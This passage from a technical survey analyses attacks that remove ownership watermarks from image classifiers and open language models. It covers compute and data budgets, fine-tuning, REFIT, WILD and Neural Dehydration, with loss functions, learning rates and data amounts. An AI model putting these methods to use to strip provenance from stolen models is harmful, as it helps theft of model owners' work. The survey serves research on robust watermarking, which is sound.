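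They also argue on theoretical grounds that watermark designers can't make attacks harder the way cryptographers can. A cryptographer can usually choose a longer key, and the work needed to break the system grows so quickly with key length that no attacker can keep up. Nothing guarantees that removing a watermark is a hard computational problem, so a scheme that takes 23 hours to defeat today could take one hour once somebody finds a better method.

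The argument from price depends on which models are considered, and a ResNet-50 is small. Li and colleagues mention an ImageNet model that required 128 graphics cards for 52 hours because its developers also wanted it to resist altered images. Those 6,656 card-hours would cost about $2,900 at the benchmark's hourly price. Estimates for older language models run to millions of dollars. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) cites $4.6 million for the computation behind GPT-3, and *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) cites about $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

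The table applies the 23% that transfer learning took on ImageNet to each of these sums.

| Model | Cost of training | 23% of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | $43 | $10 |
| ImageNet model that resists altered images | about $2,900 | about $660 |
| GPT-3 | $4.6 million | $1.1 million |
| GPT-4 | $40 million | $9.2 million |

A cost of $10 would not deter attackers, so Lukas and colleagues are right about the models they tested. A cost of $9 million would rule out most thieves, and anyone who could raise that much might choose to spend it legally instead. Yan and colleagues' expectation is therefore more plausible for large models, which are also the most worth stealing.

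The 23% figure comes from one attack on one image classifier, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for a language model. The fine-tuning experiments at the end of this section used a far smaller share.

### Tests under a fixed budget

Some researchers limit the attacker's computation in advance and test whether any attack succeeds within that limit. Bansal and colleagues gave their attacker one hour, about the time needed to train their CIFAR-10 model from scratch. They argue that an attacker with more time would do better to train a new model.

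Their scheme uses a trigger set, but the owner adds random noise to the weights while training on the trigger images. The network therefore learns to give the secret labels even when its weights change somewhat. In a black-box check of a suspect model, the owner counts how many trigger images receive their secret labels. In a white-box check, the owner makes many copies of the model, adds fresh noise to the weights of each, and takes the median of their trigger accuracies.

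Bansal and colleagues ran eleven attacks from the toolbox that Lukas and colleagues had published. They counted a watermark as removed if its accuracy fell below 30% while the model still classified more than 82% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 86% before the attack. The attacker had half of the training data and the owner had the other half. These are the results for eight of the attacks:

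| Attack | Time to defeat black-box check | Time to defeat white-box check | Change in model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all layers | 99 seconds | over an hour | +4.0 points |
| Fine-tune the last layer | over an hour | 813 seconds | +2.2 |
| Reset the last layer, fine-tune all layers | over an hour | 34 seconds | +1.2 |
| Reset the last layer, fine-tune only that layer | over an hour | 32 seconds | +0.3 |
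| Train on images altered to fool the model | 530 seconds | over an hour | −3.7 |
| Neural Cleanse (unlearning) | over an hour | over an hour | −0.9 |
| Neural Laundering (unlearning and pruning) | over an hour | over an hour | −2.5 |
| Weight shifting | over an hour | over an hour | −2.5 |

No attack defeated both checks within the hour, which Bansal and colleagues count as a success for the scheme. Fine-tuning made the model more accurate because it had not been trained on the attacker's half of the data before.

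The result looks weaker if the owner can only query the suspect model, because 99 seconds of fine-tuning, less than 3% of the training time, then removes the evidence. The scheme survives the full hour only if the owner can also obtain the weights. Bansal and colleagues also ran the attacks one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the watermark would survive the 99-second attack followed by the 32-second one, which a thief with an hour could try.

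Another of their experiments suggests that an attacker may be able to defeat both checks with less than a full training run. The attacker continues to train the stolen model on its own answers, at first adding a penalty that pushes the weights away from their old values. After 50 epochs (passes through the training data), the black-box check on CIFAR-10 read 27% and the white-box check 0%. The original training had taken 100 epochs. If the model kept its accuracy, this would count as removal under the 30% rule, with roughly half the computation of the original training.

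Bansal and colleagues also prove a guarantee, which can be translated into a minimum training cost. The guarantee holds as long as the attacker moves the weights by less than a certain distance ε, measured as the ordinary straight-line distance between the old weights and the new. For CIFAR-10 and one type of trigger image, they certify that the white-box check will read at least 51% for any change smaller than ε = 1. An attacker who uses plain gradient descent with learning rate r, on a loss whose gradient is never longer than L, moves the weights by at most rL in each step. Getting beyond the guarantee therefore takes at least

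ε / (rL) steps.

The paper calls this an upper bound, but the argument gives a lower bound on the training an attacker needs. In practice, that minimum is very small. Fine-tuning moved the weights by 2.85 in the first epoch at a low learning rate, and by about 20 at a rate ten times higher. Bansal and colleagues estimate that attackers leave the region where the watermark is guaranteed to survive after 0.03 to 0.3 epochs, which is at most 0.3% of the original training. The watermark often survives far longer, but the evidence for this is only experimental.

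Yao, Song and Jin use a different limit to test NeuralMark, which writes a 256-bit message into the weights. The owner computes the message from a secret key with a hash function, a procedure that turns any input into an unpredictable string of bits. The same bits determine which weights carry the message. The owner goes through a layer's weights, keeps those that line up with a 1, and repeats this four times. An attacker with a different key selects mostly different weights, so a second watermark should do little damage to the first. The owner needs to read at least 88.28% of the bits correctly, which a forger would achieve by chance with a probability below 1 in 2¹²⁸.

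Yao and colleagues trained the image models for 200 epochs and limited the attacks to 100. They assume that the attacker has the original training data but little computing power. In one test, the attacker took a network trained on CIFAR-100 and retrained it for CIFAR-10 while embedding a second watermark. Even when the attacker gave the new watermark a thousand times the usual weight in training, the owner could still read every bit of the original NeuralMark watermark. The detection rates of three older schemes fell to between 50% and 59%, where 50% is chance. Ordinary fine-tuning for 100 epochs also left every bit of the NeuralMark watermark intact.

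A limit on epochs doesn't limit how much the weights change in each epoch, because that depends on the learning rate. With a rate of 0.01, the overwriting attack lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by about two points, and the watermark remained above the threshold. In the reverse test, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, a rate of 0.1 reduced detection to 60.5%, but accuracy also fell to 51.9%, from around 72% with gentler settings. Yao and colleagues tested no rates in between, so the successful attack with the least accuracy loss could use one of those rates.

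A watermark survives a test like this if the chosen attacks, with the chosen settings, do not remove it in time. A slower attack may still be worthwhile. For example, a thief who removed a NeuralMark watermark in 150 epochs would save a quarter of the training, but a test that stops at 100 epochs would miss that attack. The one-hour limit of Bansal and colleagues avoids this problem because any slower attack would save the thief no computation. Neither test shows whether the watermark would survive attacks that nobody has tried.

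A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how quickly a watermark failed. Under a one-hour limit, an attack that took 32 seconds would count the same as one that took 55 minutes, although the faster attack is a far greater threat to the owner. Bansal and colleagues record the time at which each attack succeeded, and other researchers would do well to record it too.

### When extraction costs more than training

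Li and colleagues designed a watermark that the owner can embed only during the original training. The owner derives a small pattern of black and white squares from a digital signature and gives the squares pixel values far outside the normal range. The network learns to classify images correctly when they carry this pattern, and to give one fixed label when they carry its inverse. Because the network learns these rules from the start, along with how to classify ordinary images, its normal accuracy depends on the watermark.

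Li and colleagues report that relearning the task under a new watermark takes about ten times as much training as starting from scratch. When an attacker tried to add a second watermark to six models, ten epochs of training (only one epoch for one of the models) reduced their normal accuracy from between 87% and 99% to between 11% and 36% without embedding the new watermark. Fine-tuning on ordinary data for 50 epochs left both the original watermark and the model's accuracy intact.

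In model extraction, the attacker trains a new network that never had the watermark, so there is no need to remove it. Li and colleagues accept that this is extremely difficult to prevent, but argue that the thief gains little. A model is valuable because its owner collected and labelled the data and paid for the training. The thief can use the marked model to label images, but still has to find the images and train a network on them.

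They measured both of these costs on a model that recognises traffic signs with 96.1% accuracy. To measure the data, they queried the model with unrelated images and trained a substitute on its answers:

| Images used as queries | Accuracy with 50,000 images | Accuracy with 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| YouTube Faces | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Random pixels | 7.6% | 8.0% |

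The original model was trained on 39,000 images. The best substitute needed about two and a half times as many and was still two points less accurate. With an older extraction method, matching the original's accuracy required nearly 13 times as many images as the owner had used.

In the timing experiment, the attacker had 5,000 of the original training images and generated further queries artificially. Training the substitute took less time than training from scratch, although the paper's wording leaves it unclear whether it took 12.8% of the time or saved 12.8%. Generating the queries took much longer, and with that time included, reaching an accuracy of 95% took about 9.5 times as long as training from scratch.

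This seems to contradict the benchmark, in which transfer learning needed only 23% of the training time on ImageNet. The main difference is how much data the attacker had. Lukas and colleagues let their extraction attacks use the whole training set without its labels, so the attacker didn't need to generate images. The attacker of Li and colleagues had only an eighth of the data and made up for the rest with computation. A training cost therefore means little without the amount of data the attacker had. The 9.5 figure also depends on a 2019 method of generating queries, and a better method would lower it.

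### How quickly fine-tuning weakens a watermark in a language model

Developers who publish a language model's weights can build a watermark into them so that the model's text carries a detectable signal, as in the scheme of Christ and colleagues. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary text tends to erase this signal. Researchers usually measure the amount of fine-tuning in training steps, each of which updates the weights once using a batch of text, or in the number of tokens processed.

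*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested several such watermarks in Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. Two of them, KGW and KTH, were originally rules for choosing words while a model writes. KGW uses a secret key to favour a changing "green" subset of the vocabulary. Gloaguen and colleagues put these rules into the weights by training the model to imitate a copy that followed them. GaussMark adds random noise to a chosen block of weights, and the scheme of Christ and colleagues adds it to the biases of the last layer.

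They then fine-tuned all the weights, either on OpenWebText, a broad collection of web pages, or on mathematical problems with solutions. After each run they had the model write 200-token continuations of 100 news articles and counted how many the owner's detector recognised. They set the detector to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts.

| Watermark | Before | Web text, 500 steps | Web text, 2,500 steps | Mathematics, 500 steps | Mathematics, 2,500 steps |
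|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99% | 35% | 22% | 75% | 55% |
| KTH | 81% | 9% | 10% | 18% | 12% |
| Christ and colleagues | 98% | 24% | 23% | 67% | 51% |
| GaussMark | 99% | 48% | 29% | 69% | 66% |

Each step on web text used 32 passages of 512 tokens, so 500 steps used about 8 million tokens and 2,500 steps about 41 million. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on about 2 trillion tokens. The longer run therefore used roughly 0.002% as many tokens as the original training, and most of the damage to the watermark had occurred by step 500. Fine-tuning did not make the text worse by the usual measure, perplexity, which reflects how poorly another language model predicts a text.

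LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, takes less compute but was less effective. After 500 steps on web text, the detector still found the watermark in 76% of the KGW texts and 94% of those marked with the scheme of Christ and colleagues. After 2,500 steps, these rates had fallen to 52% and 62%. Modifications that involve no training, such as rounding the weights to four bits, had almost no effect on most of the watermarks.

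Another weakness of Christ and colleagues' watermark is that it relies on biases in the model's last layer. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open model has these biases, so an owner has to add them to the architecture. An attacker can then switch them off without any training.

The results for fine-tuning on mathematics are better for the owner, but they come from running the detector on news articles. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on answers to mathematical questions, none of the watermarks was reliably detectable. This test is more realistic, because a user who adapts a model to mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics. Such a user may have no interest in the watermark, in which case removing it requires no training beyond what the user would have done anyway.

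These detection rates are for single texts of 200 tokens, so they apply to checking whether a particular essay came from the model. But an owner trying to show that a service runs on a stolen model can test as many texts as the service will produce. At a false alarm rate of 5%, an unmarked model should trigger the detector about 5 times in 100, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2. After the longer run on web text, the KGW model triggered it 22 times, nearly eight standard deviations above the expected number. If false alarms on different texts are independent, the owner could still identify the model with great confidence. The KTH model triggered it only 10 times, which is much weaker evidence. A thief trying to hide a model's origin may therefore have to fine-tune it for considerably longer than these single-text rates suggest.

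Owners can also train the watermark into the model for longer. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues embedded the KGW watermark with about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. This was over 200 times as many tokens as the attacker used to fine-tune the model on web text for 2,500 steps. After the attack, the detector recognised 63% of the texts at a false alarm rate of 1%, compared with 47% for the standard version. Embedding for even longer brought no further benefit.

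*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) presents a newer scheme that lasts longer. The scheme changes the matrix that converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token, so that the model favours one of 254 green lists depending on the meaning of the preceding text. To check a text, the owner compares how likely it is under the marked model with how likely it is under the unmarked original, which stays private.

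Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on web text and tested it every 500 steps, up to 2,500 steps (about 60 million tokens). All the watermarks weakened over time, but OpenStamp remained easier to detect than GaussMark, KGW and the scheme of Christ and colleagues. They used a false alarm rate of 1%, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of Gloaguen and colleagues.

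They also fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, as many users do to turn a published model into an assistant. The detector still found the watermark in all of the OpenStamp model's news texts, but in only 70% of its answers to instructions. The detection rate on answers was 71% for the watermark of Christ and colleagues, 30% for GaussMark and 9% for KGW.

Because OpenStamp changes only one matrix, an attacker could replace that matrix with random numbers and retrain it. Bakshi and colleagues tried this, keeping all the other weights fixed. The watermarked model had a perplexity of 15.1 (lower is better). After retraining on 80 million tokens, the perplexity was about 78,500, and after 800 million it was still 352, which left the model useless. They conclude that the attack takes a lot of computation. However, 800 million tokens is only about 0.04% of the number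 Meta used to train Llama-2-7B, and the perplexity was still falling when they stopped. The experiment shows that this attack needs far more training than ordinary fine-tuning, but an attacker could train on a hundred times as many tokens and still use less than a twentieth of the number used to train the original model.

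## Dataset access: how much real data the attacker needs, and of what kind

The fine-tuning attacks on language models used web text that anyone can download. Data is harder to get when the owner trained the model on private records or on images labeled by experts. An attack that needs such data may be impractical even if it takes only a few minutes of computation.

### Four grades of access

Lukas and colleagues assign every attack in their benchmark to one of four grades:

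| Grade | What the attacker has | Examples of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | In-distribution data, up to a third of it with correct labels | Fine-tuning on true labels, overwriting |
| Domain | In-distribution data without labels | Retraining, transfer learning, most attacks on the weights |
| Transfer | Labelled data from a different source | Knockoff Nets |
| None | No data | Blurring or compressing the inputs |

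The grades are approximate. Lukas and colleagues put weight pruning and neuron shuffling in the domain grade, although neither uses any data. They put input reconstruction in the lowest grade, but this attack passes every image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, which someone must first train on real images. Researchers still record data access. *ChainMarks* (2025), which presents a newer watermarking scheme, lists it alongside access to the model's weights for each attack it tests.

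A single ranking also combines three requirements: how many examples the attacker needs, how much labelling they take and how closely they must resemble the model's training data. An attacker may find one of these easy to meet and another hard. Someone who scrapes the web can collect a million unlabelled photographs, while a small clinic may have only a few hundred X-rays but with diagnoses attached, so neither has strictly better data.

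The meaning of "transfer data" also varies. In the benchmark, transfer data comes with labels. *Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for unlabelled images from another source, which the attacker labels by running them through the stolen model.

### Why would somebody with plenty of data steal a model?

In many early tests of removal attacks, the attacker had as much ordinary data as the owner. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2021) argue in *REFIT* that this is unrealistic, because someone with enough data to train a good model can train one and has little reason to risk using a stolen one. A realistic attacker therefore has much less data than the owner.

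In their experiments, the incentive shrank as the attacker's dataset grew. A network trained from scratch on 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set reached 87.4% accuracy, about six points below the marked models. With 80% of the data it reached 93.0%, less than one point below them. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the gap was about 17 points with 20% of the data and two or three with 80%.

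All these networks learned from correctly labelled images, and the argument is much weaker for unlabelled data. Lukas and colleagues found that a removal attack can use the stolen model's own predictions instead of human labels. An attacker with a large unlabelled dataset may therefore still need the stolen model to label it.

The attack of Shafieinejad and colleagues uses no correct labels. *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) overlooks this when it criticises the attack for needing as much in-distribution data as the owner had, and argues that anyone with that much data could easily train a new model. To do so, the attack's user would first have to label the whole dataset.

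Comparing a stolen model with one trained from scratch can exaggerate the incentive to steal, because an honest developer with little data would probably start from a free pre-trained model. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the attacker wanted to classify STL-10, a dataset with only 5,000 labelled training images. Training from scratch gave an accuracy of 66.2%. Starting from a stolen model trained on ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with very small images, gave about 93% and removed the watermark. The experiment didn't test a free pre-trained model, but Lukas and colleagues cite a model that, after training on 300 million images, could learn ImageNet from as few as ten examples per class. As more such models become available, developers need less data to manage without a stolen one.

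### How much data extraction needs

Lukas and colleagues varied the number of unlabelled in-distribution images available to two extraction attacks. These are the approximate numbers needed for a successful attack under the five-point limit:

| Dataset | Size of training set | Attack | Images needed | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Transfer learning | 5,000 | 10% |
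| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Retraining from scratch | 20,000 | 40% |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | Either | At least 500,000 | 39% |

The 10% for transfer learning does not count the data used to train the downloaded network. Google had trained that network on Open Images, a collection of several million photographs. On ImageNet, this pretraining no longer reduced the data needed. With more than 250,000 images, about a fifth of the training set, transfer learning and retraining were equally accurate.

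Lu and colleagues got similar results for ordinary extraction on CIFAR-10. Their surrogates reached 82% to 87% accuracy with a third of the training data, too low for the five-point limit, and less than 49% with 2% of the data. Transfer learning combined with label smoothing, which trains the surrogate on less confident answers, reached only about 66% to 67% with 10% of the data. That is far below the roughly 89% that transfer learning needed to succeed in the benchmark with the same number of images. The choice of pre-trained network may explain the difference, but the 10% figure isn't a reliable minimum for every attacker.

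Extraction worked badly with transfer data alone. For Knockoff Nets, Lukas and colleagues drew the query images from a stored set of 1.7 million images from Open Images, which is larger than the ImageNet training set. On CIFAR-10 the surrogates kept almost all the watermarks, and on ImageNet Lukas and colleagues could not train an accurate surrogate. They conclude that access to in-distribution data is crucial for extraction.

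That conclusion may be too general, since Li and colleagues came within about two points of their traffic-sign model by querying it with ImageNet photographs. Qiu and colleagues note that data from other sources, including AI-generated images, can reduce the data needed for extraction, but that extraction still requires far more than other attacks.

### REFIT: fine-tuning with less data

An attacker who holds the weights can start from a network that already performs the task, and so needs less data. Adi and colleagues found that their trigger set survived fine-tuning, but Chen and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning was too gentle. Its learning rate was 0.001, a hundredth of the initial rate in the original training.

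To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a learning rate that began at 0.00001 and doubled every 20 epochs. Almost nothing changed at around 0.001. The effect became noticeable at about 0.005, but watermark accuracy fell far enough for removal only at still higher rates. Each increase first lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images, which then recovered as the model relearned the task from the attacker's data. Watermark accuracy did not recover because this data contained no trigger images.

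The attacker can therefore choose a learning rate without seeing the watermark. It should be high enough to lower ordinary accuracy considerably in the first few steps, but not so high that the attacker is in effect training a new model. Chen and colleagues found that an initial rate of 0.05 worked fairly well in all their experiments.

With little data, a high learning rate also makes the model forget part of its ordinary task. REFIT has two remedies. The first, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), discourages changes to the weights that matter most for the task. The attacker minimises

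L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²,

where θ* are the stolen weights, θ are the new ones and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures how strongly the model's answers depend on weight i. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of an answer with respect to that weight.

Calculating F_i exactly requires the owner's training data, so Chen and colleagues estimate it from the attacker's own data. Because this data contains no trigger images, F_i should be large for weights that the ordinary task uses and small for weights that mainly store the watermark. The penalty then protects the task weights and lets fine-tuning change the watermark weights.

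The second remedy adds unlabelled images from elsewhere, which the stolen model labels. Many of these labels make no sense, because the images may show things outside the model's classes, but they still help the new model imitate the stolen one on a wide range of inputs. Chen and colleagues used only the most likely class as the label. When they used the stolen model's full list of probabilities instead, the new model tended to keep more of the watermark.

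The table gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 model after the attack removed the trigger set of Adi and colleagues. The watermarked model scored 73.4% before the attack. The unlabelled images came from STL-10, which has 100,000 of them and shares almost no classes with CIFAR-100.

| Labelled training images | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning alone | With EWC | With unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
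| None | – | – | – | 66.0% |
| 20% | 56.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| 30% | 62.2% | 70.1% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| 40% | 65.4% | 70.8% | 72.6% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 68.2% | 72.3% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 71.7% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 73.7% |

With 20% of the labelled data, fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy by almost five points, and adding the unlabelled images halved this loss. They helped most in the classes the model recognised worst. In a model with a different watermark, the five weakest classes scored between 34% and 43% after fine-tuning alone, and between 46% and 56% with unlabelled images. Once the attacker had around 40% of the labelled data, EWC worked better than the unlabelled images, probably because more data gives a better estimate of which weights matter.

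A new network trained on the same STL-10 images, again labelled by the marked model, reached only 57.2%, compared with 66.0% for fine-tuning the stolen weights. Having the weights therefore partly makes up for using transfer data instead of in-distribution data.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an attacker with only unlabelled data came within 1% of the marked model for two of the four watermarks on CIFAR-10 and for none on CIFAR-100, although they write that this is possible on both datasets. The smallest loss on CIFAR-100 was 1.5 points, and the loss for the trigger set of Adi and colleagues was 6.6 points even with the better source of unlabelled images.

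The attack was harder on ImageNet32, where Chen and colleagues used 500 classes for the marked model, which scored 60.0%, and took unlabelled images from the other 500. With both remedies, the attacker lost about one point with half of the labelled data, five points with a tenth and eight points with none. An attacker with a tenth of the data still had good reason to steal the model, because training from scratch on that amount gave only 36.1%.

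All these results use the best settings for each watermark. The best value of λ ranged from 2 to 20,000 across schemes and datasets. A real attacker can't see the trigger set, so they can't check which settings remove the watermark and may have to accept a greater loss of accuracy to be safe.

### WILD: covering parts of the image

Liu and colleagues designed an attack, WILD, that needs no outside images. They point out that collecting a large unlabelled dataset is a burden. WILD makes ten copies of each of the attacker's images and covers a random rectangle in each copy with noise. Many trigger images carry a stamp that hides part of the picture, so a model that learns to ignore covered areas may also learn to ignore the stamp.

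This was not enough to remove the watermarks, so they added a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_aug + β · D(G(clean), G(aug)).

L_aug is the ordinary loss on the covered images, and β sets the weight of the penalty. G gives the network's features just after its last convolutional layer, and D measures how much the distribution of these features differs between intact and covered images. The penalty trains the network to represent both kinds of image similarly, which weakens the influence of anything stamped on top of an image.

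With 20% of the training data, WILD reduced watermark accuracy from nearly 100% to below 20%. Test accuracy fell by an average of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points on MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits. With 40% of the data, the best version of the attack reduced test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a point when the watermark was a stamp and by almost nothing when it was a noise pattern.

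The attack worked least well on trigger images from an unrelated source, which have no stamp to cover. With 20% of the data, the model still assigned the owner's label to between 14% and 17% of these images, depending on how the attack measured D. The benchmark's threshold for a similar scheme on CIFAR-10 is about 15%, so some of these attacks might not count as removals by that standard.

WILD also became unreliable with less data. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, two of its three versions left 97% and 48% of the stamp watermark. The third reduced it to 3%, but accuracy fell by just over five points. With the same amount of data, REFIT with a learning rate of 0.001 reduced the watermark to 2%, and accuracy fell by two points. With 20% of the data, the same REFIT setting left 96% of the watermark, although more data should have made removal easier. These results are too erratic to show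 which attack is better.

Liu and colleagues report that REFIT generally needed a carefully chosen learning rate and lost more accuracy than WILD. They tried rates only up to 0.005, while Chen and colleagues had used 0.05. The two values aren't directly comparable because the teams used different optimisers, which scale their steps differently.

### Neural Dehydration: recovering the data from the model

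REFIT and WILD usually need thousands of labelled images. Lu and colleagues tried to reduce this number with Neural Dehydration, which uses the stolen model as a source of data. A network has to memorise its trigger images, so its weights should contain enough information to reconstruct similar ones. Neural Dehydration reconstructs these images and then trains the model to forget them.

The recovery starts with 250 images of random noise for each class. The attacker repeatedly adjusts their pixels to minimise the sum of two main terms, along with two smaller ones that discourage extreme and jagged pixel values. For class c, the first main term is the classification loss, which is small when the model assigns the images to c. The second is

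Σ_l ( ‖μ_l(B) − μ_l‖² + ‖σ²_l(B) − σ²_l‖² ).

Here μ_l and σ²_l are the averages and variances that the network stored during training in its l-th batch normalisation layer, which keeps the signals inside the network on a steady scale. μ_l(B) and σ²_l(B) are the same statistics for the batch of recovered images B. Owners usually train the network on its trigger images many times to make the watermark robust, and this leaves traces in the stored statistics. Matching these statistics therefore makes the recovered images more like the trigger images. For one scheme that stamps white squares on pictures, the recovered images contained white patches.

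In the second stage, the attacker fine-tunes the model to give the recovered images different labels, and uses any available real data to preserve its ordinary accuracy. But the recovered images also resemble ordinary members of their class, so unlearning all of them damages the model.

Lu and colleagues reduce this damage in two steps. The attacker first checks whether all the trigger images share one label, as they do in five of the ten schemes the researchers tested. In these fixed-class schemes, the network trains on the shared class more often and with more varied images, so its predictions for that class are unusually stable when the attacker adds noise to the pixels and weights. If the attacker finds such a class, they unlearn only the images recovered for it.

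The attacker then splits the recovered images of each class in half. The images in the first half, which strongly activate the neurons that respond most consistently to the class, substitute for ordinary images, and the rest substitute for trigger images. In a fixed-class scheme, the attacker trains the model to keep the correct label for the first half and give random other labels to the second. The attack works without real data because the first half can replace it.

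In the other five schemes, the trigger images have various labels and share more neurons with ordinary images. Substitutes for ordinary images would help preserve the watermark, so Lu and colleagues leave them out. Without them, the attacker needs real images to maintain accuracy, so the data-free version covers only the first five schemes.

### What Neural Dehydration cost with little or no data

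Lu and colleagues counted a removal as successful if the watermark fell below the benchmark's rescaled threshold and the model kept at least 90% of its original accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 model with 94% accuracy, this allows a loss of 9.4 points, almost twice the benchmark's limit. The table shows how many accuracy points the model lost under each attack on CIFAR-10. The 1,000 labelled images are 2% of the training set, and the transfer data came from CIFAR-100.

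| Watermark | 1,000 labelled images | 2,000 transfer images | No data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (a stamp) | 0.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Noise | 1.0 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Unrelated | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Jia and colleagues | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Adi and colleagues | 7.9 | 13.5, not removed | – |
| Frontier Stitching | 4.9 | 6.8 | – |
| Exponential Weighting (relabelled ordinary images) | 4.7 | 9.4 | – |
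| Blind (a hidden logo) | 1.1 | 2.4 | – |
| Mark (pixels altered by a signature) | 5.5 | 7.0 | – |

For the five fixed-class schemes, in the upper half of the table, the average loss rose from 1.1 points with labelled data to 1.7 with transfer data and 4.2 with no data. Replacing labelled images with unlabelled ones from another dataset therefore added fairly little loss, but using no real images added considerably more. For the other schemes, switching from labelled to transfer data raised the average loss from 4.8 to 7.8 points.

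Even the data-free results would mostly satisfy the benchmark's stricter rule, as only removing the noise watermark reduced accuracy by more than five points. The results are particularly striking for the watermark that Li and colleagues designed so that the model's normal accuracy would depend on it. Pruning, the only other attack that Lu and colleagues could run without data, also removed this watermark but reduced accuracy from 93.3% to 41.9%.

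Lu and colleagues count nine successes out of ten with transfer data. The success against Exponential Weighting is doubtful because accuracy fell from 92.9% to 83.5%, slightly below the 90% of original accuracy that their own rule requires, so the count should be eight.

The results on CIFAR-100 are much weaker, although Lu and colleagues describe them as similar. With 1,000 labelled images, the attack pushed only three of the ten watermarks below the threshold, and without data it removed one of five. Some failures were narrow. The noise watermark ended at 50.2% on the rescaled measure, meaning that about 2 of its 100 trigger images still received the owner's label. But the trigger set of Adi and colleagues ended at 60.3%, or about 22 of 100 labels. An independently trained model with a hundred classes would match about one, so 22 matches would still give the owner very strong evidence.

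Owners can also make the data-free attack harder by using more trigger images. When Lu and colleagues embedded 5,000 of them instead of 100 with the scheme of Jia and colleagues, the watermark ended at 79.6%, far above the threshold. But the marked model's own accuracy fell from 94.0% to 89.4%, a large loss for the owner. Lu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could respond by skipping the step that splits the recovered images, but would then need real data to preserve the model's accuracy.

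### What attackers pay instead of data

Chen and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both attacked the trigger set of Adi and colleagues in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which allows a rough comparison:

| Attack | Data | Accuracy lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFIT | 10,000 labelled images and the unlabelled part of STL-10 | 1.2 points | Removed |
| REFIT | Only the unlabelled part of STL-10 | 3.1 points | Removed |
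| Neural Dehydration | 1,000 labelled images | 7.9 points | Removed |
| Neural Dehydration | 2,000 unlabelled CIFAR-100 images | 13.5 points | Not removed |

The thresholds differ slightly, with Chen and colleagues requiring a watermark accuracy of at most 20% and Lu and colleagues about 14%. For this watermark, a large collection of unlabelled images from another source was more useful than 1,000 labelled images from the right one. The attacks differ too, so the data can't explain the whole gap. But REFIT used a lower grade of data here and still lost less accuracy, so the grades don't form a simple scale.

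The attacker can also make up for limited data with more computation. REFIT usually added 50 unlabelled images to each batch of 100 labelled ones, making each batch 50% larger. WILD trains on ten altered copies of each image. Li and colleagues' extraction attack used an eighth of the owner's data but took about 9.5 times as long as training from scratch.

Most of the computation in Neural Dehydration goes into recovering images, and the amount grows with the number of classes. At 250 images per class, the attacker must optimise 2,500 images for a CIFAR-10 model but 250,000 for an ImageNet model. Lu and colleagues suggest spreading the work over several graphics cards, stopping the optimisation early and recovering several classes at once.

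## What the attacker must know about the scheme

Some attacks need knowledge of the watermark as well as data and computation. Yan and colleagues count this knowledge as the fourth part of the attack budget, and they prefer attacks that need none. Other researchers assume the attacker knows the whole scheme from the start. Their results are hard to compare without separating the several things "knowledge" can mean.

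### Existence, scheme, key and access

The least an attacker can know is that the model has a watermark. An attacker who is unsure can assume it does, and risks only wasting some computation and losing some accuracy if the model is unmarked.

Knowing the scheme means knowing how the owner embeds and reads the watermark. For example, if an attacker knows that the owner used the scheme of Adi and colleagues, they know that the network has memorised random labels for some odd images, but they don't know which images.

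The secret key consists of the trigger images and their labels or, in the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, the matrix X and the message. Anyone who has the key can train the watermark away and check that it is gone. Adi and colleagues accept this, and describe a persistent backdoor as one that is hard to remove "unless one has knowledge of the trigger set". They also point out that owners can use the key of earlier weight-based schemes only once, because anyone who sees it can then remove the watermark. To avoid this, they propose an interactive proof that lets the owner prove ownership to a verifier without revealing the trigger set.

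White-box access is a separate matter. A thief can hold every weight of a model and have no idea how its owner marked it, while a customer who can only send queries may have read the owner's paper on the watermark. Researchers combine these assumptions in different ways:

| Attacker | Knows a watermark exists | Knows the scheme | Has the key | Holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues, unremovability game | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
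| Lukas and colleagues, main comparison | Yes | Yes, but not the owner's settings | No | For 23 of the 29 methods |
| Shafieinejad and colleagues, black-box attack | Not needed | Not needed | No | No |
| Qiu and colleagues, threat model | Yes | Not assumed | No | Yes |

### Judging a defence and judging an attack

Adi and colleagues define unremovability with a game:

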